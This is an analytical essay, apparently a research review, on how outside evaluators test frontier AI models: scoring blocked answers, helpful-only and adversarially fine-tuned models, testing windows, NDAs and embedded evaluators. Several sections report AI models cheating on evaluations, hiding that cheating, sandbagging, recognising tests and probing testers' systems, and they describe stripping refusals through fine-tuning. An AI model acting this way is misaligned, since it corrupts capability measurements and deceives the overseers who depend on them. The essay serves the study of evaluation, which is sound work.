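Kapoor was right, because testers need to know when a safeguard is active, and Anthropic's 319-page card had disclosed only that it existed. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring, since a test of AI research ability may consist largely of the requests that the safeguard targets. The problem was limited to outside testing, however, because Anthropic based its own assessment of AI research ability on Mythos 5, which did not have Fable's safeguards.

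Even when blocking is visible, testers must decide how to score the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. With blocked questions marked wrong, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. If both scores come from the same run, the difference comes from questions Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Anthropic's filters must have diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. A chemistry student may be able to use the lower score to judge what to expect from Fable alone. But neither score measures what the underlying model can do, which is what capability thresholds are meant to address.

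### Testing a model that does not refuse

A developer can avoid guessing about refused questions by testing a helpful-only model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving such a model to a panel of specialists, who tried their own biology scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and rated how much the model would help an expert and a novice. OpenAI gives outside testers this access only when it considers it necessary for an evaluation. Testing a helpful-only GPT-5.5 would probably have settled most of what SecureBio could not determine on ABLE.

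For gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and trained versions of the model to be dangerous. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and train it on whatever they like, and the developer cannot take it back. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version could browse the web and was trained on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with planted errors. The hacking version was trained on 264 CTF challenges.

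The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. Most of its improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The hacking version improved slightly on professional CTF challenges, within the margin of error, and solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Other methods, including asking the model to choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate.

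According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training did not bring the model to High in either area. The study is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary version would have been, and it follows the proposal that developers train a model for the dangerous task before ruling the danger out. It also suggests that, for this model, a helpful-only version with a browser would have captured most of the effect in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used little training data and simple scaffolds, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

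The weaker part of the argument is the comparison with o3. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was below High partly because it was no better than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High without explaining why. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the case for placing it below High depended heavily on the fourth, which was about errors in protocols. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before release, pressed OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

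OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight as implemented. One of the eight was to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did this by publishing results for a version with only the refusals removed. Of METR's six urgent recommendations, the request for criteria was the only one it considered just partly addressed.

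### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026 METR had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it calls "railfree", so it did not have to work around an old checkpoint or ordinary refusals. It still could not measure the model's capabilities because the model cheated too much. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

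The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR trusted none of these figures. If cheating counts as failure, a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly, so the figure may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts has the same flaw as refusal-corrected scoring, because the model's behavior determines which tasks count. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

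METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not Critical for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is thin evidence for an outside evaluation, and OpenAI also had to approve the evaluation before METR could publish it. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on OpenAI's. The long-term trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it. But full automation of AI research is a very high bar, so METR could judge that the model fell short without the precise measurement that a closer threshold would have required.

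*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

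When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI uses another AI model to search for cheating and has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score. These checks take time and only establish that an answer is invalid. To find out whether the model could have solved the task without cheating, the tester has to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

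### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, because it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic looked for this in 2,440 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded the transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a cutoff. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but made a real effort. In two, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard at a sensitive part of a biology task. In the last, the model declined to game a speed test.

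Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning sandbagging and that the helpful-only version's hesitation had probably not affected its verdicts. That is plausible, since the hesitation rarely seemed to make the answers worse, and several of the most important biology tests were harmless tasks that gave the model no reason to hold back. But none of the tests in the sample was critical to Anthropic's verdicts. The check also depended on visible signs, and AISI's results on cheating suggest that a model can break the rules without writing down its intention. The nine transcripts show that "helpful-only" describes the developer's aim, which the developer may not fully achieve.

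The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they underperform in them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives recognition rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did, but this is not necessarily reassuring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) explains that the newer model may notice tests less often, or may notice them and not mention them.

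Anthropic tested the effect of awareness of being evaluated by suppressing the patterns inside Mythos 5 that seemed to represent it. Misbehaviour rose modestly in the clearest case. The experiment measured the model's behaviour rather than its ability to perform tasks, so it does not show that awareness lowers capability scores. Awareness may even raise them. In one biology test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 gave the fact that it was probably in an evaluation as part of its reason for helping.

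## How much time and access outside testers were given

A tester has to read a failed run, change something and try again to find out whether the failure reflects a weak model, a refusal or a badly fitted scaffold. Outside testers usually do this in the last weeks before a release, on whatever version of the model the developer can give them. Publicly reported access periods range from about one to two weeks.

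Most of what is known concerns METR's tests of OpenAI's models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation reports METR has published since 2023. These reports cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, but none from Google or Meta.

### What testers do with the days

METR had two weeks to test an early version of OpenAI's o1-preview and six days to test a later one. According to OpenAI's system card of September 2024, METR received the early version on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and the later o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before OpenAI released the models.

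METR first ran o1-preview and o1-mini in a basic scaffold, where they had trouble using tools and reacting to feedback, and o1-preview did worse than public models. But they seemed better than public models at planning, suggesting corrections and writing code in one step. METR then built a scaffold around these strengths, in which the two models advised other models. The resulting agents did about as well as the best public model METR had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the basic scaffold. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that its first scores were low partly because the basic scaffold did not suit it.

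METR concluded that the two models did not exceed the best public model, but could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. Problems with the speed of OpenAI's connection also made METR's comparison on AI research tasks imprecise. A result like this is only a lower bound, so a developer cannot use it to rule out a capability.

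The same thing happened with o1 three months later. In a basic scaffold, the checkpoint METR tested seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having o1 choose among six options at each step. According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card, o1 with the adapted scaffold did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the basic one, and about as well as people who had two hours per task.

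Even then, METR considered roughly 70% of the failures probably spurious, which left a wide range of possible scores. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and 70% of its 60 failures are probably spurious. Then 42 tasks are in doubt, and the model's score in a well-fitted scaffold could be anywhere from 40 to 82. METR would have to fix the problems and rerun the tasks to find out. METR also did not know which format OpenAI had trained o1 to use for its tools. A tester can discover a format by trial and error, but OpenAI could have saved METR the trouble by telling it.

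The fullest public log is in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected almost all of its published results after this notice, in the second week of a two-week evaluation. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November.

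The first week was still useful, because testers can use an early checkpoint to debug their tests. METR read many of its failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed abilities its scaffold did not provide. It also had to adjust to OpenAI's interface, which had no option for requesting several answers at once. The scaffold therefore used more tokens per action, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used. To look for cheating, METR had a program based on GPT-5 check 385 runs. The program flagged 27, and METR's staff read those and confirmed 14.

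### The windows on record

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only about a week before the model's release in February 2025. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days. It did not say how long the other outside testers it named had worked on those models: Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (a security company since renamed Irregular) and the American and British government institutes. The two institutes had also tested a pre-release version of o1 together. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called those results preliminary and a partial assessment.

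METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes what METR saw for GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR mentioned an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August. In the table, "not stated" means that the source in the last column gives no length.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time | Version and access | Main limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 26 August to 9 September; later version from 3 September | Early and later versions; adapted scaffold | No confident upper bound | OpenAI |
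| o1, 5 December 2024 | METR | Not stated | Earlier checkpoint; adapted scaffold; no information on tool formats | About 70% of failures probably spurious | OpenAI |
| o1 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Command line; no access to the model's hidden reasoning | Tests did not directly assess the risk of catastrophe | OpenAI |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | Before release | Pre-release version | Preliminary, partial assessment | US AISI and UK AISI |
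| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | From one week before release | Earlier checkpoint | Not the released version | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints; simple scaffolds; some of OpenAI's own results | Might not have detected deliberate underperformance | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | Not stated | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Apollo: reasoning traces might allow further assessment | OpenAI |
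| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Interim report by 1 August | Reasoning visible; answers to a checklist | Method needs considerable work for stronger models | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks from 4 November | Two checkpoints; some reasoning visible; answers to a checklist | Relied on statements by OpenAI that METR did not verify | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's report of 26 June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version; raw reasoning | Cheating made the measurement unreliable | METR |

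Access to a model's reasoning matters most when a tester wants to know why a score is low. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had to ask o1 for short summaries of its thinking, which a deceptive model could falsify. METR saw no signs of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but noted that outputs alone might not reveal it. For GPT-5, an automated review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a sample of only 81 transcripts and drew no confident conclusions from it.

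METR also acknowledged that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with "simple agent scaffolds", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. It expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores. It had already measured o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, above what it had projected from earlier models. Still, METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

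### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had drastically cut the time for safety testing. According to a summary of the story in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months of testing for GPT-4. The sources attributed the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

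City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week for safety tests. One person testing the full version of o3 called the new approach "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", according to TechBriefly (2025). Sources who had reviewed GPT-4 said they discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that automation had made its testing more efficient. When a former employee complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of finished models, the company answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI maintains that no standard requires it to train a model further on dangerous tasks before testing it,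 and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

Windows Central describes both OpenAI's safety division and third-party groups as having had "just days", but the evidence is much better for the third-party groups, where there are dates to compare. METR had 15 days with o3, more than the "less than a week" reported in the press. Both accounts can be true, because METR worked on earlier checkpoints, while the tester who called the process reckless had the full version. METR also said under its own name that its time was short, so the complaint about outside testers' time does not depend on anonymous sources.

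The report's claim about OpenAI's own staff is harder to judge. In both 2024 o1 system cards, OpenAI said it ran its tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training, with a final round before launch. If it did the same for o3, "just days" may describe only the final round. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing how long its staff spent testing each version.

OpenAI's argument about automation is partly reasonable. A company can quickly rerun multiple-choice questions on a new checkpoint, and METR itself uses a program to decide which runs people should read. But METR would not have learned through automation that o1-preview worked better as an adviser, and automation does not shorten a trial in which people spend weeks with a model. OpenAI acknowledged in its o1 card that contact over weeks or months may have effects that its tests do not capture.

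The reply about checkpoints is weaker, because OpenAI had published a counterexample. In September 2024 it tested a near-final o1-preview on hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, and then tested the final version. The score rose from 26.7% to 43.0% on high-school challenges and from 2.5% to 7.3% on professional ones. The two versions were not nearly identical in hacking ability, although OpenAI rated the model low risk for cybersecurity either way.

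The contrast with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the six-month figure doesn't show how many people were testing or how many hours they spent. It is more worrying that testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's concerning abilities, since none of the windows in the table lasted nearly that long. Testers are now better prepared. METR brought about 170 tasks to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all with estimates of how long they take people. This preparation speeds up the search for dangers testers already know about, but probably does little to reveal ones they haven't thought of.

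Developers' deadlines do not explain every case of light elicitation. METR spent only about a working day on each of the six Chinese models, although no company had set a deadline. An evaluator with few staff and many models to test might not use extra time to test each model more thoroughly.

### Whether longer access changed the results

The best evidence that testing time matters comes from results that changed during the testing periods. At first, o1 appeared to perform worse than a public model, but after a few changes to the scaffold, it outperformed the best public model. If METR had stopped after its first runs, it would have reported the wrong ranking.

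Evaluators who returned after a release have provided less evidence. METR published a longer report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on 31 January 2025, almost two months after o1 came out. But METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, so the report added detail about the original work and did not test the released o1. Apollo Research also later published a deeper analysis of its pre-release tests of GPT-5, but *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* covers how often the model deceives and does not show whether more time would have revealed greater ability.

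In METR's June 2025 data, o1-preview has a time horizon of 22 minutes (margin of error 11 to 40), compared with 18 minutes (9 to 35) for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margins overlap, which is consistent with METR's finding in September 2024 that the two models were about equal. This does not show that two weeks was enough time, though, because METR may not have done any more elicitation between September and June. METR's June figure for o3, 92 minutes, matches its April figure, probably because both come from the same runs.

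The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation is more informative because METR worked out how much its estimate depended on decisions that a hurried tester might get wrong. Its main time horizon estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised this to 3 hours 28 minutes, and also counting successful cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper margin of 17.4 hours. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse than METR's, with an estimated time horizon below an hour. That comparison is approximate because METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

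Even the largest of these corrections did not change METR's conclusion. METR had projected an upper limit of less than 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the next six months, and judged even that too low for the dangers it was considering, such as a tenfold acceleration of AI research. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a rough measurement was enough because the models were so far from a dangerous level of capability.

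This reasoning also explains how METR could offer reassurance in 2025 after failing to put a ceiling on o1-preview's capabilities a year earlier. It still had no way to measure a model's true limit in two weeks, so it combined its score with other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and said that it could not rule out a sharp break in that trend.

### Access in 2026

The testing periods that outside testers have disclosed did not get longer. METR had two weeks with the early o1-preview in 2024 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, and SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR has since published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the versions and materials OpenAI provided but not how many days METR had to test them.

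OpenAI gave METR much more information over time. In 2024, METR did not know how o1 had learned to use tools. By November 2025, OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its Codex software. Such help can be more useful than extra days of testing because testers do not have to rediscover what the developer already knows. It also makes the outside evaluation depend partly on the developer's word, and METR assumed OpenAI's assurances were true without independently verifying them.

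OpenAI also began to give government testers more space in its system cards. It left the institutes' results out of the o1 card, but the contents list of its GPT-5.5 card has separate sections on cyber tests by Irregular, the UK institute and CAISI (the renamed American institute).

METR has meanwhile started doing work that does not depend on a release date. It ran one risk assessment exercise from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. When it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators can use this kind of access to answer different questions than they could by spending time with a model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether later models are merely getting better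 at evading the developer's monitoring. It said an evaluator needs deep access to the company's internal systems to establish this.

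## What outside testers are allowed to publish

Before working on an unreleased model, outside testers usually sign a contract that limits what they can tell the public. Developers often want to keep private the details that would reveal a weak test, such as prompts, failed runs and scores of unreleased versions.

### OpenAI's contract terms

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, who all sign non-disclosure agreements. Testers may publish noncommercial research based on their work if OpenAI first approves it in writing. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models output and any work a tester produces with them. The terms are also confidential, so testers need permission to disclose them.

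The definition of an unreleased model covers every version or snapshot that is not public on the day the tester wants to publish. When OpenAI releases a model, its earlier checkpoints and any helpful-only version remain confidential. Testers can learn the most about elicitation from these versions. A tester who found that the helpful-only version scored far higher than the public one would need OpenAI's permission to report the difference.

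Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Confidentiality also doesn't cover noncommercial research on versions that anyone can use. A tester who suspects that its pre-release score was too low should therefore be able to repeat the test on the public model and publish the result. That would not help much with tests of dangerous biology, because the public model may refuse to answer.

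OpenAI says it uses non-disclosure agreements so that it can share confidential information that testers need. It reviews testers' publications to protect that information and to check the facts. It pointed to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

The confidentiality argument is sound, because a developer would share fewer secrets with testers if it expected those secrets to be published. Factual accuracy is a poor reason for a right of approval, because OpenAI could send corrections and let the tester decide whether to accept them. Some of the facts in question, such as whether a run failed because of the model or the scaffold, are also what an outside tester is there to judge.

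### METR's note on its independence

METR stated at the start of its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about risk. It said the review had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it considered the arrangement an excellent step forward.

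The report itself supports METR's account. In it, METR wrote that the model had cheated too much for METR to measure its abilities, which a communications team would have had good reason to cut. But METR could vouch only for how it responded to OpenAI's review. Such a note can't rule out that testers leave things out before the review because they expect an objection or want access to the next model.

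### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic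 cannot veto their reports.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The terms in the last two rows of the table come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

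| Evaluator | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models undermine human control during training, tests or internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
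| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a test of its monitoring | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI redacts confidential information |

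The four OpenAI projects cover safeguards and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. None is designed to check whether the company under-elicited a dangerous capability. METR may run elicitation experiments, but only to bring out misbehaviour. A reader who doubts a biology or hacking score in an OpenAI system card will probably learn little about it from this first phase.

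OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles OpenAI published in September give a developer time to fix problems before a report comes out. A delay makes sense when a finding describes a way around a safeguard, but much less sense when the finding is that a test was too weak. Nobody can exploit that finding directly, and a delay of a few weeks could mean it comes out after the release it should have informed.

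An unusual rule in OpenAI's terms bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company stopped improving a scaffold after two days because the release was near. Apollo could investigate further, but it could not publish the claim based on the remark alone. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

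Critics told NPR that OpenAI had offered much less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that OpenAI fell short of its promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce did get some useful terms. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions.

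### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how the results of these arrangements can be made useful now that companies have promised access. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a detailed answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgement. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Published detail also lets other developers try a method and see whether it works for them.

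She concedes that full openness is impossible. METR's August 2026 investigation of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and code. That omission would be serious in a capability test, because outsiders can't judge the elicitation without knowing how the tester prompted the model.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The report fell far short of Cotra's ideal. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed important evidence it could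 not discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. The assessment therefore had unusually deep access but included no elicitation by METR.

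METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

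METR had found earlier redactions easier to accept. In October 2025 it judged the redactions in another Anthropic risk report to be justified on balance and accurately marked. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence for withholding details about how to speed up AI research, but it would be a poor reason to withhold basic facts about a capability test, such as the number of attempts, the token budget and the version tested. Those facts would give a rival little help and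 would not teach anyone to make a weapon.

### Audit cards

Readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn what conditions the evaluator worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a standard summary for this purpose, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. The summary covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Integrity includes how the auditors were selected and paid, which can reveal conflicts of interest.

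Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed such information, with 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. Seven reports gave minimal information about access and resources and the other 13 gave none, for an average of 0.35. Only three reports, all by developers, gave any information on integrity, where the average was 0.15. METR's report on o1-preview scored 1 for access and 0 for integrity, the same as OpenAI's o1 system card. These scores measure only disclosure, so a weak test could score well if its report described its weaknesses.

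METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol serves as a partial audit card, since it lists what OpenAI provided and who had to approve the text. An audit card should always include who had to approve the text, because a right of approval can matter as much as a payment. Transluce plans to document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees, but disclosing the conflict does not remove it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second point is more serious, because METR cannot make Anthropic act on its criticism or renew its access, whereas its November disagreement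 with the company over the warning threshold suggests that it can be critical despite the ties.

### Whether a restriction has hidden an elicitation problem

There is no clear public example of a contract or redaction hiding an elicitation problem. Testers have reported many such problems before or soon after a release, including failures by o1 that were probably spurious and refusals by GPT-5.5.

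The closest case is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, whose public version sounded more certain than the private one. But the dispute was over how to describe an estimate, and nobody showed that the estimate came from a weak test. The dispute became public because METR could read both versions and publish its disagreement.

The lack of examples is only modest evidence that nothing is hidden, because an effective restriction would leave no trace unless the tester had the right to disclose it. The 2025 contract excerpts contain no such right. METR has it at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have it at OpenAI, so if they report no restrictions, that will be stronger evidence that there were none. Any hidden problems are most likely in results from checkpoints and helpful-only models, which outsiders cannot retest. If the GPT-5 contracts included the two-year limit, some of those results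 could become public in 2027, unless they count as trade secrets.

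## OpenAI's biology tests of o1-preview, examined one by one

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and rated its biological risk medium, one level above GPT-4o. The company had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A high rating at the time required a model to enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could not do this, because creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replicate".

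That autumn, Luca Righetti asked what evidence supported this sentence. OpenAI had not said which results it relied on, but three multiple-choice tests in the system card dealt with laboratory skills. Righetti checked each test against the two premises of a rule-out, taking the real task to be coaching a novice through laboratory work. None satisfied both premises. He could show this from the system card and some published papers, without access to the model.

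OpenAI asked the model each question 32 times and graded its most common answer. The expert scores are not in OpenAI's card. They come from the research organisation FutureHouse, which wrote two of the tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | Near-final o1-preview with safety training | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% (final version: 81%) | about 79% |
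| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | about 60% |

Righetti quoted 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% as the near-final model's scores, but in OpenAI's charts they are the scores of the version without safety training. The error is harmless because the two versions differ by at most three points, and the scores of the version without safety training better reflect what the model can do.

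### ProtocolQA

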